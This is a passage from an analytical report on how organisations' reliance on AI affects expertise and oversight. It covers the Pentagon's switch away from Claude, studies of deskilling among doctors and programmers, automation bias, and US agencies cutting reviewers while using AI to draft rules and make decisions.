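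The Pentagon was also an unusually powerful customer. Anthropic feared that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement. A city council or hospital in a dispute with its AI supplier could also look for a rival, but it could not order thousands of other firms to stop dealing with the old supplier.

Even the Pentagon may not have escaped all the terms it disliked. OpenAI at first accepted its demand for flexibility. Scientific American reports that OpenAI then added surveillance guardrails like those Anthropic had wanted, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, came under heavy pressure, some of it from inside the company. A customer can escape one supplier's demands by switching to a rival, but less easily if the rivals or their employees share that supplier's concerns.

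The Pentagon also switched early, after using Claude for about two years, when many of its staff could still remember working without it. We therefore cannot tell from this episode whether leaving an AI supplier gets harder with time. Michael admitted that Anthropic was already "deeply embedded" in the department by March, which suggests that two years is long enough for a supplier to become awkward to remove.

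### From one AI model to another

The Pentagon kept delegating to AI after it removed Claude, because most of the work went to other companies' models. The main reported exception was searches that staff switched to doing by hand in Excel, and the official who described this change thought it was wasteful.

The Pentagon's use of AI was spreading while it removed Claude. In July 2026 a task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. Another official told Vincent that staff could not bring work to the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official wanted them to learn a new skill. But such a rule also means that nobody in the office completes a product without AI, and their skill at working without it may fade.

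Sankar's description of targeting suggests how many people it would take to do the work without AI. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. Assuming ten working days in two weeks, the old method took 500 person-days, so the military would need about 500 planners to plan that many strikes every day without AI. These are a supplier's figures, and the military could also decide to carry out fewer strikes. But if the figures are even roughly right, staff could not simply go back to the old method and keep up the current pace. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT avoids that problem because it needs no additional planners.

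Changing suppliers does not make the work easier to check either. One person who reviews in four hours what 50 people used to prepare in two weeks has far less time to examine each strike, whichever company built the model. This is true even if, as Sankar insists, AI does not pick the targets. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, which implies that the replacements are about as hard to inspect.

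To test whether it could end its delegation, the Pentagon could have a planning team work for a week without any AI, and compare the speed and quality of its plans with those of a team that used it. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether the unaided team was getting worse. The switch from Claude was not such a test, because it did not require anyone to work without AI.

### Several models and one platform

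Michael said that even without the dispute, the Pentagon would have been wrong to rely on a single model, because the leading company can change from month to month and a sole supplier might fall behind. He wants several suppliers, all on the same terms. Having several would protect the Pentagon if one company withdraws, raises its price or builds a model that refuses too much.

The protection could weaken over time if each model is used for different work. Michael already describes the models as having different strengths for different missions. If analysts build one set of tools around Grok and another around ChatGPT, the Pentagon could have four suppliers but none ready to take over a particular task. To keep the models interchangeable, it would have to regularly run the same work through more than one of them, which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

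Having several models also does little to reduce dependence on the company that connects them. Claude reached the Pentagon mainly through Palantir, which now offers the replacements. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other national security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, at least five times the value of Anthropic's agreement. Sankar says that customers' ability to switch models has been driving Palantir's commercial growth. As models become easier to replace, a customer's tools and habits may come to depend more on the platform. The Pentagon has not had to test how long replacing the platform would take.

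## What happens to doctors' and programmers' skills when AI does the work

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other models without testing how well its staff could work without AI. Researchers have run such tests on doctors, programmers and paid volunteers by taking the AI away and measuring what they can still do. The results are relevant to the prediction that expertise decays after work is handed over. People who stop practising may lose a skill, which researchers call deskilling, and beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill in the first place.

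### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma, called the adenoma detection rate, is a standard measure of skill because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems can analyse the video live and mark suspected growths on the screen.

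*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall.

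But other things besides AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test these explanations.

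Other results also make a loss of skill less certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published criticism, reports no significant decline in two other measures. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Even with the AI on, the doctors found an adenoma in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. That difference could also be chance, but it may be a sign that something lowered detection whether the AI was on or off. The cause could be the workload or the mix of patients, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully in both cases.

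Two later studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

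| Doctors | When they worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Before AI, then on days when it was off | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Before AI, then after its removal | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Before AI, then after its removal | 31.9%, then 36.3% |
| Japan, 53 of mixed ability | In rooms without AI, over three years | No decline |

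The Norwegian percentages are for polyps of at least 5 millimetres, not adenomas, so only the changes can be compared with the Polish ones. Those changes are also imprecise, and for the experienced Norwegians the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement mostly disappears after adjusting for which of them did the examinations. These doctors also gained an average of 17 months' practice between the two unaided periods, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

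Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once they stop. The Japanese result counts somewhat against this, since that centre was also using AI throughout. But its doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, and the study wasn't randomised. These studies make a rapid, permanent loss among experts less likely, but a smaller one remains possible. A randomised crossover trial, in which doctors work with and without AI in random order, would be a much better test, and Budzyń and colleagues call for one.

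### Programmers learning a new library

Randomly assigning access to AI is easier with programmers than with doctors. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote code at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

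The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*). If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), a skill people need to supervise code that AI writes. The group without AI had more practice at debugging because its median member ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

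Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the AI | Number | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
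| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. This doesn't show that AI does no harm to people who ask it for explanations, because the groups are tiny and the participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

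The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it cannot show whether programmers forget what they already know. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the results are not only about novices. Participants used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with AI agents, which can complete such a task with almost no human input.

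In an early pilot, Shen and Tamkin told some participants to work without AI, but 35 per cent of them used it anyway. The researchers had to move to another recruitment platform and record people's screens. An employer that wants to know what its programmers can do without AI would probably have to supervise the test just as closely.

### Taking the AI away in the middle of a task

Several trials in 2026 removed AI partway through a session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 354 American adults 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had an AI assistant that had already been given the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning. That group solved 57 per cent of the last three problems, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent. The group that lost the assistant also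 skipped almost twice as many.

Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the unaided group but not those who had passed with the AI's help. A second experiment with 667 people used a preliminary test instead, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 for the unaided group. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was now small enough to be due to chance.

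In that second experiment, AI users who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who mostly asked for hints solved 76 per cent. The few who ignored the AI solved 89 per cent, well above the group that never had it. Since an AI they didn't use can hardly have improved their skills, some of these differences probably reflect who chose to rely on it. The groups had done about equally well on a preliminary test, but that test was easy and could have missed differences in skill at fractions. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so those who had just lost the AI may have done worse because they were annoyed rather than less able.

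*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results from an experiment that did pay for correct answers. The experiment randomly assigned 124 people to solve logic puzzles with no AI, cheap hints or more expensive hints. Once the hints stopped, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-hint group took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group and 87 for the expensive-hint group. The number of hints people had taken did not predict how much they improved, after allowing for their initial ability and how long they worked on each puzzle before asking for help. People who worked alone for longer improved more, though again they chose how long to wait.

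*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with a game scored in discs. AI help improved people's play while they had it, but made no reliable difference afterwards. Those who often explained their reasoning to the AI later played better than people who had never had help, by 1.78 discs a game (95 per cent confidence interval 0.69 to 2.84). People who had used AI rated their own unaided play more highly than people who had not, although on average they had not clearly played better. Asking staff whether they could manage without AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

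### When AI works as a teacher

The AI's design seems to matter as well as the user's habits. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. Those with it did 48 per cent better in practice than those without, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where it wasn't available. Liu and colleagues note that a version of the AI tutor built to guide students rather than answer for them partly prevented this harm.

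AI can also improve people's skills when they do the work themselves and it comments on their attempts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and coached them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large effect. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports a smaller pilot in which trainees and junior radiologists learned to spot cleft lips and palates on scans of unborn babies. Over four rounds of tests on a fixed set of cases, trainees who learned with AI detected 68 to 72 per cent of the clefts, against 55 to 63 per cent for those taught conventionally. Junior radiologists also benefited from learning with AI.

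These successes come from systems designed for teaching. An office that buys AI to get through its work faster has less reason to choose a system that makes staff attempt each case first.

### Catching the AI's mistakes

Many organisations require a "human in the loop" to review or approve what an AI system produces, but this works only if the reviewer notices errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article on medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to reach the right diagnosis, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. Researchers call this automation bias. It differs from deskilling because the participants evidently had knowledge they failed to use. But inexperience makes it worse. Junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice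 more often.

Hospital records are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracks 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after their hospitals introduced AI, they rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged, and later they rejected fewer. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have begun checking less carefully. A hospital could find out by occasionally including a scan with a known answer and a deliberately wrong AI reading, with a safeguard to keep it from affecting any patient's treatment.

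In ordinary practice, however, a randomised trial found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of doctors who had not, and a computer program could barely tell the two sets apart. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it does not show what the doctors would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

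Few studies follow the same reviewers for long. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. The AI improved their accuracy while they used it, but their accuracy on new claims immediately afterwards declined from week to week. The paper also cites work by Karny and colleagues that found no loss or gain in skill once help ended.

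### Practising without AI

Aviation faced this problem long before medicine, because autopilots fly much of a typical journey. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends that pilots regularly switch the autopilot off and fly by hand. Similarly, Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the surgeon Joseph Sakran want doctors in training to regularly handle cases without AI, according to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on their article in The Guardian.

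The aviation advice shows that a regulator took the risk seriously, but not that occasional practice is enough to prevent it. The colonoscopy studies roughly test whether practice is enough, because the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived. If AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. In Japan, where half the rooms had no AI, detection did not fall. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed, which a day without AI does not provide by itself.

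If AI finds growths that doctors miss, patients receive worse care when doctors practise without it. Practising on recorded cases would avoid this, but would not teach doctors to handle the camera. Wu and colleagues' experiment suggests an easier option, which is to leave the AI available but make people think before using it. People who paid more for hints took about half as many as those who paid less, although this difference was statistically weak, and they were no slower afterwards than people who had never had AI.

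Some lost skills may not be worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Within 15 or 20 years, surgeons could deal with many of those complications using the newer methods. This is a good argument for letting an old skill go when the new technology can be used to fix its own failures, but a weaker one when people need the old skill to notice those failures, as radiologists do when an AI misses a clot.

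### How an organisation can lose skill when no expert does

Nearly all these studies test individuals over minutes or months. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that comes closest to the case of a department that automated its work years ago. A group of accountants had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is one group, but it suggests that hour-long experiments may miss slower skill loss.

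An organisation can also lose expertise by not replacing experts who leave, even if those who remain are as skilled as before. For example, Britain's corps of naval constructors stopped recruiting before the Astute contract. Suppose a department has 100 engineers with 25-year careers, spread evenly, so that four retire each year. It buys an AI system that does the beginners' work and stops hiring. Ten years later it has only 60 engineers, but their average experience has risen from 12.5 years to 17.5, so a test of individual skill might show an improvement. If the department then starts hiring again, only 20 of the original engineers will be left by the time the first new recruits have ten years' experience.

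Continuing to hire beginners may not be enough if AI does the tasks they would have learned from. In *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026), Rachael Bedard, a doctor, writes that AI improves her work but worries about its effect on trainees. An experienced doctor can judge an AI's suggestion against years of cases she worked out herself. Bajaj and Sakran argue that doctors who forget how to reason may be able to relearn, but those who never learned may not. Nobody has yet followed trainees long enough to know.

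A department that wants early warning of skill loss would therefore have to test both recent recruits and senior staff without AI, and compare the recruits' results with those of earlier recruits at the same stage. It would also need to count how many people at each level of experience have done the whole job themselves.

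## US civilian agencies with fewer staff and more AI

If handing work to AI weakens oversight, the effect should appear early in organisations that lose reviewers while adopting AI. US civilian agencies have done both since January 2025. They are an imperfect test, because most of the staff departures were not meant to make way for AI. President Trump ordered agencies to shrink, and often it was only after they were short of staff that officials looked to AI to do the work. In Canada's payroll reform, by contrast, the government cut particular jobs because it expected software to do them.

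### Who left

GAO, Congress's auditor, collected staff counts from 22 large departments and agencies. Its *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that, excluding the Department of Defense, staff numbers fell by about 173,000, or 11.6 per cent, between December 2024 and January 2026. The Department of Education lost 46 per cent of its staff, the General Services Administration (which buys technology and office space for other agencies) 37 per cent, and the Department of Agriculture 18 per cent. Homeland Security lost less than 1 per cent.

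Across all 22, layoffs made up about 2 per cent of departures, while resignations and retirements made up 83 per cent. These included about 129,000 people who accepted a "deferred resignation", which paid them for some months after they agreed to leave. Managers choose which jobs to abolish in a layoff, but employees decide whether to leave under a voluntary scheme, so an agency can unintentionally lose the only person who understands a system.

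Experts left at a higher rate than other staff. Kettl (2026), in *The number of federal employees is down*, calculates that the workforce had shrunk by 13 per cent since the end of 2024, but by 16 per cent in the pay grades that hold most specialists. The most experienced specialists left at the highest rate. Pay grade is a rough measure of expertise, but the pattern is worrying given the Californian evidence that roads cost more after senior engineers retire.

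*The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) finds that departures had slowed to about the usual rate in the first eight months of 2026, and that permanent hiring had recovered to about a quarter below normal. These are averages, and some gaps are severe. Since January 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs has lost about 2,600 of the examiners who decide disability claims and hired 19. Of 822 new tax examiners, 821 are on temporary or fixed-term appointments.

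Agencies had replaced 20,600 of the people who took deferred resignation, according to an analysis reported in *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disputed the findings, saying that about 85 per cent of those who left had not been replaced. The two figures roughly agree, since Kettl counts about 141,000 people in the programme and 20,600 is about 15 per cent of them.

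These counts depend on data that OPM publishes. On 1 December 2026, *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (Heckman, 2026) reported that OPM had disabled two public dashboards, calling this a precaution while it reviewed the data behind them.

The government also lost some of the people best placed to judge AI. It closed 18F, a team in the General Services Administration that built software for other agencies. Staff also left the US Digital Service, which did similar work from the White House and is now called the US DOGE Service. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of official records by the Brookings think tank, reports that the Biden administration had planned to hire several hundred AI specialists by September 2025. New recruits are easier to dismiss during probation, which can last up to three years,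 but nobody has established how many of these specialists lost their jobs. In 2024, agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills. From the start of 2025 to spring 2026, they advertised 160 full-time jobs that required AI expertise.

### More AI, mostly built by contractors

Agencies must publish lists of how they use AI. In 2025, 41 of them reported more than 3,600 uses, 69 per cent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the increase reflects clearer instructions about what to report. The lists are also inconsistent; for example, some agencies counted ordinary statistical programming languages as AI. They omit the Pentagon, parts of the intelligence services, and anything done by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led. Among the uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, nearly 60 per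 cent were still pilots or had not started.

Brookings gives enough detail to estimate the number of uses at five agencies, which can be set beside GAO's staff counts.

| Agency | Change in staff, December 2024 to January 2026 | AI uses reported in 2025 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | −19.6% | 450 |
| Social Security Administration | −13.7% | 33 |
| Justice | −8.8% | 315 |
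| Veterans Affairs | −7.3% | 370 |
| Homeland Security | −0.9% | 240 |

Homeland Security adopted a great deal of AI while keeping nearly all its staff, and Social Security lost one employee in seven but reported few uses of AI. Staff shortages are evidently not the only reason agencies adopt AI. Five agencies are too few to establish a pattern, though, and the number of uses is a rough measure of adoption, because a single use may be a translation tool or a system that screens thousands of people.

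Spending has grown even faster than the number of uses, but most of the money is military. The potential value of federal AI contracts rose from $4.6 billion in 2024 to $91.8 billion in 2026, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026). The Pentagon accounts for about $90 billion of that, the Department of Commerce for $197 million and NASA for $45 million. The amount agencies had actually committed rose from $675 million to $7.2 billion, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*.

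Spending may understate how much civilian agencies rely on AI, because suppliers have offered them discounts. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares these offers with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft gave the government earlier in the decade, and warns that such offers are not really free. If an agency builds its work around a discounted tool, the supplier could use that dependence to charge more at renewal (hold-up). However, the Pentagon's quick replacement of Claude suggests that competition between AI companies could keep prices down.

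Contractors helped build 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI systems whose origins agencies disclosed. Projects not yet deployed were split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Agencies may be building more themselves than they used to, or they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to finish them. In either case, as Brookings points out, they need their own technical staff to supervise the contractors.

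The official lists also suggest weak oversight of the most consequential systems. Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", which obliges them to describe how they tested the system, how they monitor it and how people can appeal. They omitted some of this information for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in operation. An agency may have tested a system without reporting it, so the figure measures poor disclosure and is only indirect evidence of poor testing.

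The label has become narrower. Under the Biden administration it covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome, but now it covers only AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Agencies removed the label from 32 uses between 2024 and 2025, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of these cases, they said AI was not the principal basis for the decision. That reason holds only if a person makes the decision. An official with a few minutes per case may approve nearly everything the software recommends, and this cursory review would then exempt the system from the extra safeguards.

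### An official calls human review "untenable"

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government. He said his department no longer had the staff or contractors to do it, and he wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

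Rojas proposed safeguards for AI agents. Each agent would have access only to the files and functions its task required. The department would monitor its networks and tools continuously and use "zero trust" security, in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. He would let agents run without a person only where an agency had analysed its networks, managed its risks well and kept a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. He also called for national regulation of AI and said he partly disagreed with the administration's wish to leave developers alone.

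These safeguards limit the damage an agent can do outside its task, but they are much less useful against bad work within it. For example, an agent with permission to assess farm loans could misjudge every application without opening a forbidden file, and network monitoring would show nothing unusual. Someone who knows farm loans would have to check a sample of the decisions. Monitoring also reduces the need for staff without removing it, because someone has to read the alerts.

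Still, Rojas has a point about resources. The trials with health professionals show that human reviewers often accept wrong advice, and an overloaded reviewer is unlikely to do better. An agency that admits it cannot review everything may look for another safeguard instead of believing that a reviewer in name only protects it.

Other officials at the conference disagreed or took a different approach. Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He compared AI to a gun in a child's hands, where the adult who handed it over remains responsible. His agency belongs to Homeland Security, which has kept nearly all its staff, so he may find human review easier to staff. Bill Watkins of the National Nuclear Security Administration said his agency used only specific models so that it could trust their output, and that it monitored them continuously.

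Rojas's remark shows that a shortage of reviewers has become an argument for dropping review, much as a shortage of pay advisers became an argument for launching Phoenix. He was giving his own view of IT work, however, and the remark does not establish how many Agriculture systems run without review.

### Drafting regulations with Gemini

Federal regulations are a good place to look for weakened oversight because the law requires several checks. An agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons, invites public comments and must answer the important ones. A White House office reviews major rules. Anyone harmed by a final rule can ask a court to strike it down if the agency did not reason properly.

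The news organisation ProPublica reported that in December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft rules. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and be ready for White House review within 30 days. He wanted "good enough" rules, not perfect ones. One employee understood that the staff's job would become proofreading Gemini's drafts.

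If the presenter was right and staff had to do only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent of the work, each rule writer could produce five to ten times as many rules, but only if checking the AI's draft took no longer than that share of the old job. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that checking could take longer than writing the rule from scratch, because staff would have to verify each source the AI relied on and also look for evidence it had missed. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, and neither side has published timings. But someone who only proofreads a draft may miss omissions that a writer who had spent months on the subject would notice.

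| Check on a rule | Who does it | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and legal review | Agency specialists and lawyers | Transportation lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers |
| Central review | A White House office | Transportation wants to send it drafts much faster |
| Public comments | The public, with replies from the agency | Some agencies use or are testing AI to sort and analyse comments |
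| Court challenge | Affected people and groups | Agencies do not disclose which rules AI helped to write |

Agencies other than Transportation also have AI tools for rulemaking. The Treasury has reported one that can pick out regulations to repeal and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Center for Progressive Reform describes the housing department and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau using another, SweetREX. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

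Agencies may need some of this help, because the public is using AI too. Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the plan. Human staff could hardly read that many comments closely. But if AI writes the comments, summarises them and drafts the replies, officials may no longer learn anything from the consultation.

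The courts are the strongest of these checks, but Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that people can't challenge a rule over the use of AI unless they know that AI helped write it. Agencies do not acknowledge this for specific rules, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed, according to her abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A challenger can still attack a rule for bad reasoning or missing evidence without knowing who or what wrote it.

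Existing law may require agencies to disclose more about their use of AI. Ascher explains in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies must already disclose the important facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions in any computer model they use. His organisation, Governing for Impact, asked OPM whether it had used AI on a proposed rule about civil servants' jobs and, if so, what prompts it had used and how staff had checked the results. Ascher concedes that the law may not cover every use of AI. Agencies may also be unable to answer some questions. According to an article in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, they often buy AI under rules for ordinary commercial products, which are poorly suited to making a supplier reveal its training data or audit logs.

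The Environmental Protection Agency has refused to release its impact assessments for high-impact AI tools. PEER, which represents public employees in environmental work, and another group appealed the refusal in September 2026, according to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

There are few documented errors. One employee recalled that when the presenter at Transportation asked Gemini for a proposed rule, the result seemed to lack the text that would become law. That was a demonstration, and any lawyer would have noticed the omission. The department had also used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, but had not published it when ProPublica reported the plan. The lack of known errors in published rules is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders do not know which rules to examine.

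The plan may also be less ambitious than it sounds. Two senior technology officials told ProPublica they doubted the Transportation Department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. Dooling herself thinks it makes sense to try these tools, with a lot of scepticism. Agencies have long had outside help writing rules, and an AI draft that experts rework isn't necessarily worse than a consultant's.

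### Assessors paid by the companies they assess

The federal government outsources some of its oversight of technology. Since 2011, a programme called FedRAMP has decided whether commercial cloud services are secure enough for government data. Many AI tools reach agencies through such services. FedRAMP relies on outside firms to examine each service. The government calls these firms independent, but ProPublica found that the company under examination hires and pays them. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had engaged a firm called Kratos to guide it through its first authorisations and then to carry out annual assessments.

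Letting a company choose and pay an outside assessor is better than the arrangement in Deepwater, where contractors certified much of their own work. Investors find financial audits useful even though companies pay the auditors. But such a system depends on somebody who can catch a lenient assessor. FedRAMP's own staff are supposed to do this, but they are few, and DOGE made the office an early target, according to Dudley. If the government chose the assessor and charged the company a fee, the assessor would have less reason to please the company, though somebody in government would still need to understand the assessment.

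This weakness predates the cuts. According to a separate ProPublica investigation, FedRAMP authorised a Microsoft service called GCC High to handle sensitive data despite years of concern about its security, and FedRAMP's evaluators were still troubled by the service in late 2024. Like the Coast Guard's engineers, they had evidently noticed problems. Fewer staff would make problems harder to notice in the first place.

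An authorisation also covers only security. A cloud service can protect its data while an AI model running on it gives bad advice about a disability claim, and a FedRAMP assessor would have no reason to check that advice. The government is now trying to speed up authorisation. This may be overdue, since technology companies and agencies have complained for years that the process is slow, but it gives a small office less time to review each service.

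### Time saved and experts recruited

Gray Barrett of the State Department told the October conference that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week on average, though this is his estimate and not a measurement. If each of the department's 27,403 employees saved that much time, it would equal the work of about 1,370 full-time staff, or roughly a third of the 4,245 people the department lost. That would be a substantial gain, but saving time on drafting emails does not replace what departed employees knew about particular countries.

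AI has also improved some services. Facial recognition has helped to shorten waits at airport security, according to Brookings. In a survey of more than 13,000 travellers, opinions of the security agency had improved mainly because its staff communicated better. The officers were still there, and technology may have freed them to pay travellers more attention. Skerry, although a critic, cites a 2016 project in which the Food and Drug Administration used AI to find previously unnoticed links between drugs and harmful side effects. Staff could not easily have read all the reports, so AI added to the agency's oversight of drug companies.

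Some agencies are trying to rebuild expertise. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) describes a plan for 2027 to 2032, published in October 2026, in which GAO makes oversight of AI a priority and promises to hire specialists in AI and data science faster. GAO is unusually well suited to this role because it found many of Deepwater's problems, but departures have badly weakened its own IT unit. The State Department now teaches new diplomats how to use AI and when not to. The US Tech Force programme brings in technologists for two years. This supplies current skills quickly, but each group leaves at about the time it has learned how an agency works.

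Hiring AI specialists has support across the political spectrum. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls for more of them in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* and blames the shortage on slow recruitment and low pay. OPM would normally lead such an effort, but it has lost a third of its staff. According to GAO, OPM's inspector general reported in November 2025 that the cuts had left immediate gaps in what the agency could do.

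AI specialists would fill only part of the gap. They can test whether a model is reliable, but judging its answer on a veteran's disability claim also requires someone who has decided such claims.

### Measuring the effect on decisions

There is strong evidence that agencies have fewer experienced staff and more AI, but not yet comparable evidence that their decisions have got worse. To find out, an agency could ask experienced examiners to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer, and compare the results. It could also track how often people win appeals or courts strike down its rules, although both take years and depend on who can afford to bring a challenge.

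Even a single system is difficult to follow from one year to the next. The government's combined list leaves out the identification numbers that some agencies assign to their AI systems, and Brookings could match only about 1,000 uses between 2024 and 2025. Renaming a system can make its history hard to trace.

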